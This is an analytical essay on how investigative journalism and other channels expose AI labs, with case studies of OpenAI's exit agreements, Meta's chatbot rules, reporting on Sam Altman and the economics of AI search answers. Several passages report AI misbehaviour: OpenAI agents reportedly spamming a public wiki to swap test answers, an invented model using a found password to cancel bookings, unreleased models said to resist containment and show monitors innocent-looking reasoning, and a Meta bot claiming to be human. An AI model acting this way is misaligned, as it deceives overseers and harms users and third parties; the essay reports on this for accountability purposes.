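# Shrinking investigative journalism and the outside scrutiny of AI labs

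## How outsiders learn what an AI lab does

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Outside scrutiny is the work that people outside a lab do to find out how its models behave and how its managers run it. This includes investigative reporting, which is original reporting that establishes facts the company has not chosen to publish. Officials, lawyers, academics, specialist testers and, occasionally, website owners whose sites a lab's software has overloaded also scrutinize labs.

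News organisations are losing income, partly because AI products now answer questions that used to bring readers to their sites. Whether this weakens scrutiny of the labs depends on how much of that scrutiny came from reporters and whether others can do the same work.

### What a lab knows that outsiders do not

AI labs have a much larger information advantage over outsiders than most companies do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as security and protecting trade secrets, but it can also hide practices such as training on copyrighted work without a licence.

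Outsiders cannot easily check a lab's work by repeating it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Independent researchers therefore mostly study finished products, with the same access as customers. This leaves out the leading companies' most capable systems, which are kept internal and not offered to the public.

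*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that user complaints, outside research, press coverage and competitors' analysis all reveal information about a released model, whether or not its maker wants them to. Outsiders have none of these sources for a model used only inside the company. Such a model may also run with fewer safeguards. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal research system might be able to change code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, notes that it is unclear whether labs assess internal systems as they do released ones. If they don't, their staff may discover a fault only when something breaks. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

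Labs publish a good deal about themselves, though apparently less than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they make public, gives an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 of 2023. Companies that put more effort into answering the index's questions score considerably higher, so part of the drop may reflect less effort and not just more secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes what labs could release about their internal models, with redactions where necessary. It concedes that a company might treat any such list as the most it needs to do.

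### Eight channels and four steps

Facts get out of a lab through eight main channels, and the people in each see different things.

| Channel | What these people can see | Where they tend to struggle |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own statements | In principle, everything | The company decides what to include |
| Reporters | What sources tell them, documents, public traces | Getting inside material and checking technical claims |
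| Insiders | Their own part of the work, internal messages | Speaking without losing a job or breaking a contract |
| External evaluators (outside bodies that test models or check safety practices, with access the lab grants) | The models and records the lab opens to them | Publishing what the lab would rather keep private |
| Regulators | What the law makes a lab file, such as incident reports (notices of a safety failure) | Knowing what else to ask for |
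| Courts | Internal documents and sworn testimony, through discovery (the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents) | Somebody has to sue first, and cases are slow |
| Independent researchers | Released models and traces on the open internet | Internal models and internal decisions |
| Victims of incidents | The damage | Tracing it to a cause |

Scrutiny has four steps. Someone has to notice that there is something to know, verify it well enough to rule out a mistake or a grudge, and publish it. The fourth step is the consequence, if there is one, such as a repair, a fine, a resignation, a new law or customers leaving.

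People who notice damage caused by AI agents may be unable to identify the cause. In June 2026 a moderator of a dormant German programming wiki noticed a flood of spam and cleaned it up, but had no way of knowing what it was. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the spam came from a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) swapping answers to a test. Outside researchers published that explanation in September. Larger organizations are better able to investigate for themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and then issued a detailed account of what OpenAI's agents had tried to do there, as Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

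Regulators, unlike reporters, can impose consequences on a company, but they may start from the company's own account of events. Kwon and Casper find that California's SB 53, which covers the largest AI developers, requires labs to file confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and sets up no independent way to check the summaries.

Nobody has good figures on which channel reveals the most about AI labs. The closest evidence comes from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using roughly 800 news articles on each to try to identify who first prompted its exposure. Employees accounted for 17% of cases, the media for 13%, regulators outside the financial markets for 13%, auditors for 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission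 (the federal markets regulator) for 7% and private litigation for 3%. Weighting cases by the resulting fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%.

Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when a story named no source, but they admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter, so the employees' share could be too low and the media's too high. Fraud at a listed company also shows up in accounts and share prices, while a model's misbehaviour may not, so the percentages probably don't carry over to AI. Two other findings seem more reliable. No channel came close to uncovering all the fraud, and the shares could change. After new auditing standards in 2002 gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud, auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%.

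### Four kinds of fact

"What happened?" is several questions at once, and an invented case makes it easier to pull them apart.

Suppose a lab called Larkfield tests an unreleased model overnight by having it collect hotel prices. The model finds a password in a public file, logs in to a hotel group's booking system and cancels 4,000 reservations. In the morning, Larkfield's engineers stop the test, change the settings and tell nobody outside the company. The head of safety reads an engineer's account of the cancellations the day after they happen. The chief executive reads it two days before the launch, but still releases the model on schedule, three weeks after the test, because a rival is about to release something similar.

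The model's actions are the easiest part for outsiders to establish. The hotel group has server logs, and a researcher might match the network addresses in them to Larkfield. An evaluator with access to the model could also try to reproduce its actions.

Some of what Larkfield did is public, such as the release date. But the hotel group knows only that nobody rang to apologise. An outsider can learn that the engineers stopped the test and changed the settings only from Larkfield's records or from someone who was there.

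What managers knew, and when, is recorded in emails and memos, which outsiders can't recover by rerunning the model. Outsiders learn it from an employee, a court order, an official with the power to demand documents, or a confession. Sometimes they can guess from traces left outside the company. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that visits from OpenAI's network addresses had reached the German wiki just before the agents' activity stopped, and inferred that the company knew about the activity at the time. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show who at the company knew or how far up the news went.

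The reasons for a decision may not be written down anywhere. Larkfield's chief executive might tell the board that the fault was fixed, tell a friend that the rival left no choice, and believe both. Sworn testimony helps outsiders work out the reasons, as do matching accounts from several people who were in the room, but their conclusion is still an interpretation.

Blame depends mostly on what the company knew and whether it launched anyway. A model that cancels hotel bookings is an engineering failure, possibly an honest one, but launching it despite knowing about the problem is more serious. Somebody with excellent access to Larkfield's model could still miss what the company knew, while a reporter with one good source could find that out and get the engineering wrong.

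### Four tests for any channel

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, say outside scrutiny has two purposes, to check what a developer claims and to uncover problems it has missed or preferred not to look for. To show why claims need checking, they point to tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. They argue that scrutiny works only if the developer gives up some control over who does it and who pays them, what questions they ask, what they can access, and what happens to the results. They had testers and auditors in mind, but their list can be broadened slightly into four tests that also apply to reporters, courts and everybody else.

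1. Access to inside facts: can these people reach models, records or staff that the general public cannot?
2. Freedom to choose the question: can they follow a lead where it goes, or has the lab, a contract or a statute fixed the subject in advance?
3. Freedom to publish: can they tell the public what they found, including the parts the lab dislikes, without its permission?
4. Independence from the subject's money: could they displease the lab and keep their income?

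The first test, access, conflicts with the others. A lab that grants access can also refuse it, which Anderljung and colleagues describe as a veto in practice over the whole exercise. Reporters mostly avoid that veto, but for inside facts they depend on people who leak confidential information without their employer's permission. Access on its own guarantees little. The auditors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, failed to uncover and report a continuing fraud, which Anderljung and colleagues attribute partly to the auditors' lack of independence from management.

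Reporters don't automatically pass the other three tests either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) calls journalists structurally independent, unlike a company reporting on itself, but its data suggest that they use this freedom in predictable ways. Among the American outlets sampled, right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its social, economic and environmental harms. Some publishers also have licensing deals under which an AI lab pays to use their articles.

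The four tests do not measure competence, so a newsroom with one overworked technology reporter might pass them all and still misread a safety evaluation. Anderljung and colleagues treat expertise and resources as separate requirements, which seems right because hiring can fix a lack of skill but not a contract that forbids publication.

### The rival views

Sulzberger, publisher of *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, argues in *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square* that reporting is hard to replace because someone has to find things out before anyone else can discuss them. He says AI products can mine the public record but struggle to add to it.

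Sceptics argue that the press is a poor check on the AI industry, however well it checks others. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises research which found that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value.

A third camp thinks auditors and the law can do better than leaks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They think independent auditors should therefore have access to non-public information, including governance records and interviews with staff, and publish conclusions others can rely on.

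Some people expect scattered outside researchers to fill the gap left by shrinking investigative journalism, since a model that acts on the open internet leaves traces anyone can study. The four people who explained the wiki edits put their data online for others to check.

A person could hold two or three of these at once. Where they really part is over four matters of fact.

Reporting on AI labs may not be shrinking even if investigative journalism as a whole is, since a newspaper can close its city hall desk and keep its AI correspondent. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay by a staff member of Tarbell, an organisation that supports journalists covering AI, cites a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide cover the subject full-time and roughly 100 part-time. It also describes AI as one of the few topics newsrooms want to expand. The second claim is rather more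 persuasive because it runs against Tarbell's interest in the field looking understaffed.

Kwon and Casper say that companies often respond with real improvements once a problem becomes visible. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) covers a statement OpenAI made after the agency had reported on the wiki. But making a statement takes little effort, and a company that improves after exposure might have improved without it. Showing that conduct gets worse when nobody is watching would require evidence from places that lost their reporters.

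In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, accept that developers currently can have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. The public learned of these negotiations from a news agency's anonymous sources, which slightly weakens the case for auditing as a substitute for journalism.

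A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger. The law protects only some of these reports, and only when they go to certain recipients. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees who came forward by name alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. A lab may also ask departing staff to sign an exit agreement, a contract that can forbid them to criticise the company. If Larkfield's engineer could safely take the memo to a regulator or post it under her own name, she might never need to call a reporter.

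## What reporters have uncovered about AI labs

People who left OpenAI before May 2024 were in much the same position as Larkfield's engineer, except that criticising their old employer could also cost them millions of dollars. The public learned this because several of them gave their paperwork to a reporter. Reporters later investigated Meta, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Together, these stories are strong evidence that reporters find out things others can't, but the evidence that anything changes as a result is less consistent.

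### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, left with a friendly message. Jan Leike at first posted only that he had resigned. A few days later he explained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get enough. According to Lawfare, OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as he and Sutskever had gone. Other safety staff had also left, and *OpenAI exodus* presents the May departures as part of a long pattern.

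Most former OpenAI employees didn't say why they had left. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed why they had stayed silent. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement that barred former staff from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company that they already owned after working there long enough. Equity is a large part of OpenAI's pay. Many Silicon Valley companies ask departing employees to keep secrets, but few threaten to take back pay that they have already earned.

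Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He refused to sign, and said publicly that this had meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum. An OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both statements can be true, because a threat of this kind works on people who believe it, even if the company never carries it out.

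Altman responded on 18 May that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that soon leaked that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Piper published a follow-up in Vox, using hundreds of pages of documents that former employees had given her. She posted the most important ones so that readers could check them. A holding company managed OpenAI's equity, and its incorporation papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' shares or to stop them selling. Altman had signed those papers on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave departing employees 60 days to accept a release or lose their equity.

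Piper also reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign its termination papers. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative warned that not signing could affect their equity. After another former employee declined to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his shares. It told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which employees of a private company can sell their shares for cash. This left him with shares he couldn't sell, though OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had taken nobody's equity.

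Gizmodo took the signatures to suggest that Altman knew about the provision. That slightly overstates the evidence, since chief executives sign plenty of papers they haven't read closely. Still, the public could now compare his denial with a dated record, when before they could only decide whether to believe him. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and Kwon sent an apology that did not answer the question.

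OpenAI then said that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise not to criticise had been mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed on 23 May, six days after Piper's original story, that the company was releasing most former staff. Altman's apology was about the equity threat, and the general release from the duty of silence came only as Piper published the documents. OpenAI might have fixed the wording without Piper's reporting if Kwon's team really had spotted the problem a month before, but this timing makes that less convincing for the non-disparagement clause, which mattered most to outsiders. Even after the release was announced, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few of the hundreds of people affected had publicly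 confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

Piper did more than pass on what former employees gave her. Each of them mostly knew about their own case, and many current staff did not know about the agreements at all. Piper compared the papers of several people, asked four specialists in employment law whether the terms were normal, and read the incorporation documents through to the signature page. She also kept her sources' names out of the story. That protection still matters to people inside OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company fired safety researchers in October 2026.

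In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former lab employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff speak publicly when internal channels had failed. Members of the group told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was putting profit and growth first and had used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was more sceptical. The letter set out principles but described no particular episode, so outsiders had nothing to check. Piper's stories, by contrast, established what OpenAI's contracts contained, though they left the larger question of its attitude to safety mostly open.

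### Meta's chatbot rules

By the summer of 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and *Fast Company* had reported that some of the company's sexually suggestive bots resembled children. Readers of those stories could reasonably have assumed that the bots were breaking Meta's rules.

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters then obtained the rules, a document of more than 200 pages that Meta called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour when training the bots. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, and included sample lines. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist.

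Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were mistakes and contradicted company policy. That is hard to defend, because so many departments had approved the document. Meta deleted the passages on flirting with children after Horwitz asked about them and before he published on 14 August. It left other passages he had pointed out unchanged and declined to give him the new version.

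A companion story that day came from the family of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had declined after a stroke. They gave Reuters the transcript of his chats with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The bot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet it, and he died three days later. Both stories are on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reproduces the articles behind the pair's 2026 award.

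Horwitz's reporting also suggests a possible motive. Two unnamed people told him that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. Meta did not comment. Their memories of meetings are much weaker evidence than the document, which Meta admits it wrote, but they are consistent with it. Nobody could have learned about those meetings by chatting with the bots.

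Within a day, Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025) announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chairs. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and version of the standards and said he meant to learn who had approved them and how long they had been in force. Senator Edward Markey had urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots. He repeated the request in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, and this time he could quote the company's own rules.

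In the following months, Meta went further and announced that its bots would no longer discuss sensitive topics with teenagers, a change that The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* links to the leaked document. In January 2026 it temporarily withdrew its AI characters from teenagers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) noted that a trial in Los Angeles over harm to children was due to start the following week, and Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) mentioned inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general. Reuters's questions led directly to the August deletions, but the January pause may have been due as much to Meta's lawyers as to the reporting.

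Horwitz and Tham later obtained internal documents about scam advertising on Meta's platforms. They show how plainly a company may write down its reasons, though they were not about AI. In a February 2025 document, managers told the team vetting suspect advertisers not to take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

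The same papers show why public data may not be enough for researchers or regulators. Meta runs a searchable public library of its adverts, and officials in several countries used it to look for scams. Meta's staff worked out which words the officials were likely to search for, ran the searches themselves and deleted the scams they found. This did some good, since it removed real scams. But staff described the work as changing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and an official who saw fewer of them in the library would probably have thought that the whole problem was shrinking. It's hard to see how anybody outside Meta would have discovered otherwise without a leak.

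### What colleagues wrote about Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days he was back and most of the board had resigned. Only a small group knew what the directors were referring to.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Sam Altman in *The New Yorker* on 6 April 2026. Farrow said the work took a year and a half and more than 100 interviews, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The written evidence came mainly from two people. Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents for the board in 2023, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports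 that some directors had seen this collection as proof that Altman could not be trusted with the technology. The other main source was more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew.

Farrow and Marantz described their reporting in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. By Farrow's count, they spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, counting the final fact check. Altman told them that he was averse to conflict and inclined to please people, and that he had changed over time. They found no single act that explained his firing, but they found many occasions when people said he had misled them. Some were trivial, such as his skill at table tennis, and others were serious, such as the safety testing a product needed.

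Reporters can uncover proposals that a lab's managers discussed and dropped, which leave no trace in its products or regulatory filings. Early in OpenAI's history, for example, its leaders discussed a plan to have the United States, China and Russia compete for access to its future AGI. Some employees were so alarmed that they threatened to quit. OpenAI responded that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and it never carried out the plan.

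Amodei and Sutskever, who wrote the main documents, both have reasons to think badly of Altman. Amodei now heads Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and Sutskever has also founded an AI company. Their accounts are more credible because Amodei made his notes before Anthropic existed and Sutskever wrote for fellow directors, not for a magazine. Still, someone who keeps 200 pages of notes at work is probably already in a dispute and will tend to write down what supports their side. The papers are good evidence of what two senior colleagues believed at the time, but weaker evidence of what Altman intended.

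People with an interest in the story also tried to use the reporters. Farrow said that officials, investment firms and competitors had phoned him with lurid claims about Altman's private life, and that intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of whom Musk was paying, had been circulating dossiers. Musk helped to found OpenAI and was suing it. After months of checking, Farrow and Marantz found nothing to support the most serious claim and wrote that it appeared to be untrue. So the worry about rivals feeding stories to the press is well founded, and the reporters dealt with it here by taking the time to check. A newsroom that could spare a reporter for only a week would have had to either print the rumour or ignore everything its sources said.

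### Fears about unreleased models

Farrow and Marantz wrote mostly about past events, but *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) covered a decision that the labs had yet to make. The story, published on the news site Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about the internal debates.

They told her that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or produced an innocent-looking train of thought for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to keep the models inside the company, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought that executives no longer understood how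 serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge said they feared that their bosses would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe and that the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. That delay came before the story, so the story could not have caused it.

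Outsiders have almost no other way to learn about such models, but the evidence is thinner than in the other investigations. Readers can inspect the contracts that Piper posted, but they can't tell from Mills's story which tests her sources meant or how many of the two dozen people held each opinion. Part of the story was also already public. Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Altman had praised his own chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Mills added the extent of the doubt among staff and their suspicion of their managers.

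Mills's sources seem more likely to have been describing their worries than promoting a product. Those who think reporters help to inflate AI may have another reason to suspect the story, since "too powerful to release" is a flattering description. But the sources also said that the problem could slow the whole AI boom, which shareholders in Anthropic, by then a listed company, would hardly want to read.

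### What a model test would have missed

The table sorts the four investigations of AI by the kinds of fact they supplied.

| Investigation | What the model did | What the company did | What managers knew | Why they acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox on exit agreements | Nothing | Threatened leavers' equity | Signed the papers, though Altman denied knowing the terms | Left to inference |
| Horwitz on Meta's chatbots | Flirted and claimed to be human | Permitted romantic talk with children in writing | Several departments approved the rules | Two sources say Zuckerberg found cautious bots boring |
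| Farrow and Marantz on Altman | Very little | Considered having governments compete for AGI | Directors had Sutskever's evidence in 2023 | Many conflicting accounts |
| Mills on unreleased models | Resisted control in tests, at second hand | Debated whether to release or train | Staff say executives underrate the danger | Staff fear that profit comes first |

Outside testers could have established only what the models did, and only for Meta, whose bots anyone could use. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter tested Big sis Billie by chatting with it, and the bot invited the reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan. For the unreleased models, an evaluator with access would have served the public much better than Mills's sources, because a good evaluator could say what the test was and how often the model failed it.

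Reporters did well at establishing what managers knew, most convincingly when they had documents. They were less successful at establishing motive, and none of the four investigations proved why an executive made a decision. Their best evidence of motive was testimony from people who had been in the room or who worked for someone who had. That testimony still gives a regulator or a judge a place to start, and it is more than a model test can provide.

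### Late, and mostly about OpenAI

The coverage is lopsided toward OpenAI. Vox and *The New Yorker* investigated OpenAI, and Axios wrote about OpenAI and Anthropic. NBC's story on legal threats to nonprofits and the reporting on the German wiki also concerned OpenAI. None of the four investigations was about Google DeepMind or xAI.

Reporters may have uncovered more about OpenAI because it behaved worse, but they also had more reason to look and more people to call. It makes the best-known chatbot, and it has had a public boardroom fight and a stream of senior departures. Contented staff would leak less, but so would frightened staff, so a lack of stories about a company is poor evidence that it is well run. Meta is a partial exception, since Reuters needed only one document, rather than a wave of resignations, to expose its chatbot rules.

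Reporters can also be very late. OpenAI's equity provision was about five years old when Piper found it. Sutskever's memos took more than two years to reach the public, and Amodei's notes took longer. How much the delay matters depends on whether the practice is still going on. OpenAI was still sending out the exit agreements in the spring of 2024, so exposing them helped people who were leaving then. The memos would have been most useful in November 2023, when employees and investors had days to decide whether to back Altman or the board, though they might have backed him anyway. By April 2026, OpenAI had become a for-profit company with a new board and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and undoing any of that would have been far harder.

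Labs could fairly complain that leaks are a haphazard way to hold them to account. Sources choose what to hand over, and readers of a leaked memo usually can't see the reply to it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the advertising documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. The remedy is more disclosure, but Meta declined to provide its revised chatbot rules when Reuters asked.

### Why one story changed policy within days

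OpenAI began to release its former staff six days after Piper's first story. Nothing as clear followed the *New Yorker* article. A week after it came out, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, discussed whether any of the legal problems it raised could change the company's course. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reports that in May Bret Taylor, who became chairman of the board when Altman returned, defended him in court as "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies. Altman was still chief executive in November.

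On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman to request a briefing and all documents on how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. The same month, six Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine similar concerns before OpenAI's share sale, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. In the committee's letter, its chairman, James Comer, relied on a *Wall Street Journal* story of 16 April about Altman's private investments and on a Reuters report of what had come out in the litigation over OpenAI's nonprofit status. The letter does not mention the *New Yorker* article published a month earlier, which may have made politicians more willing to listen, though no document shows that it did.

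The *Journal* had given Comer specific facts to ask about. Altman put $375 million of his own money into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, in 2021. He later proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in it, in a deal that would have multiplied Helion's value more than sixfold. A committee can ask who reviewed that proposal and demand the minutes, but it can't make a similar request about a hundred people's impression that Altman is unreliable.

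The exit agreements were even easier to fix. The problem was a few sentences in a standard contract, which OpenAI's executives could quickly delete. The company lost no money by giving up a power it said it had never used. The people with the most reason to be angry were its own staff, who owned equity on the same terms and whom rivals would gladly have hired. In the *New Yorker* case, only the board could have acted on the central complaint, and most of the previous directors had lost their seats after trying. Quick results therefore seem to depend less on how much a reporter uncovers than on whether someone can easily fix the problem and has a reason to do so.

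Exposure may also make later reporting harder by discouraging insiders from keeping records as detailed as Sutskever's seventy pages. According to the *Journal* story that Comer quoted, some OpenAI employees avoided an internal chat channel about the Helion proposal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

A story can also matter long after it appears, because other people build on it. Nolan (2025) described "The OpenAI Files", a report in which two nonprofit watchdogs used legal documents, insiders' accounts and press coverage to argue for reforming the company. Comer's committee has the authority to investigate any matter at any time, and it began with what reporters had already published. Of the nine footnotes in his letter, eight cite Reuters, *Forbes* or *The Wall Street Journal*, and the other cites the rules of the House of Representatives.

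## Whether AI is cutting the money that pays for this reporting

Comer's committee could cite Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* because both had paid reporters to investigate before anyone knew whether there was a story. Many news organisations fund such work partly with income from readers who arrive through a link, and AI products now answer many of the questions that used to bring those readers. There is good evidence that news sites lose visits this way, but much less evidence that the loss has affected the reporters who investigate AI labs, partly because most of their employers don't depend mainly on clicks for income.

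### From a lost click to a dropped investigation

Someone who wanted to know when a new law took effect used to search Google and click on one of the links. If the link led to a news site, the site showed the reader adverts and perhaps an offer to subscribe. Since May 2024, Google has placed an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the links for many searches, and chatbots such as ChatGPT also answer questions directly. A reader who is satisfied with the answer never visits the site, so the publisher immediately loses the advertising income. It also loses a possible subscriber, but that loss takes longer to show up in the accounts because existing subscribers keep paying.

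Investigations are vulnerable because they rarely pay for themselves. If a newspaper pays a reporter $100,000 a year and she spends eighteen months investigating one lab, her salary for that time is $150,000, before editors and lawyers. If each visit to the story earns two cents in advertising, the newspaper needs 7.5 million visits to cover her pay, and even one million would be an excellent result. The rest has to come from subscribers and from cheaper material such as recipes, match reports and phone reviews. AI answers can replace this material most easily because much of it answers simple questions. If that income falls and an editor has to save $150,000, she can drop the investigation without annoying readers, because they never knew about it.

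Sulzberger's main argument in his 2026 speech was that AI companies have broken a bargain with news publishers. Search engines and social platforms took a growing share of the advertising money that used to go to newspapers, but sent readers in return. He says AI companies take articles without permission or payment and use them to keep the readers as well. He fears that the number of journalists who do "expensive, difficult" original reporting will keep falling. The *Times* spent more than $2 billion on its journalism in 2025. Sulzberger adds that AI products would get worse, because they depend on reporters for new facts.

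Sulzberger calls the AI companies' conduct theft. That is for the courts to decide, but his economic argument doesn't depend on it. Even if a chatbot's maker had paid for every article, users would still have less reason to visit the publishers' sites. Payment would matter only if it came close to the income publishers lose, and he doubts licensing deals will bring in that much.

Publishers have made a similar complaint before, when they accused news aggregators such as Google News of stealing their readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, review the research and find that it mostly contradicts that claim. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, for example, visits to Spanish publishers fell. Google defends Overviews in the same way, arguing that they make searching easier and include links that send people to useful pages.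 But an aggregator shows a headline, so readers still want the article, while an Overview may already tell them all they wanted to know.

### How many clicks an Overview costs

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and Pew repeated each one in April to see whether it produced an AI Overview. About 18% did. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

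These rates give a rough estimate of how far clicks fall as Overviews spread. If a share *s* of searches shows an Overview, 100 searches produce 15(1 − *s*) + 8*s* clicks on ordinary results. At the 18% that Pew found, that is 13.7 clicks, about 8% fewer than the 15 expected with no Overviews. If 60% of searches showed an Overview, there would be 10.8 clicks, or 28% fewer than with none. If every search showed one, there would be 47% fewer.

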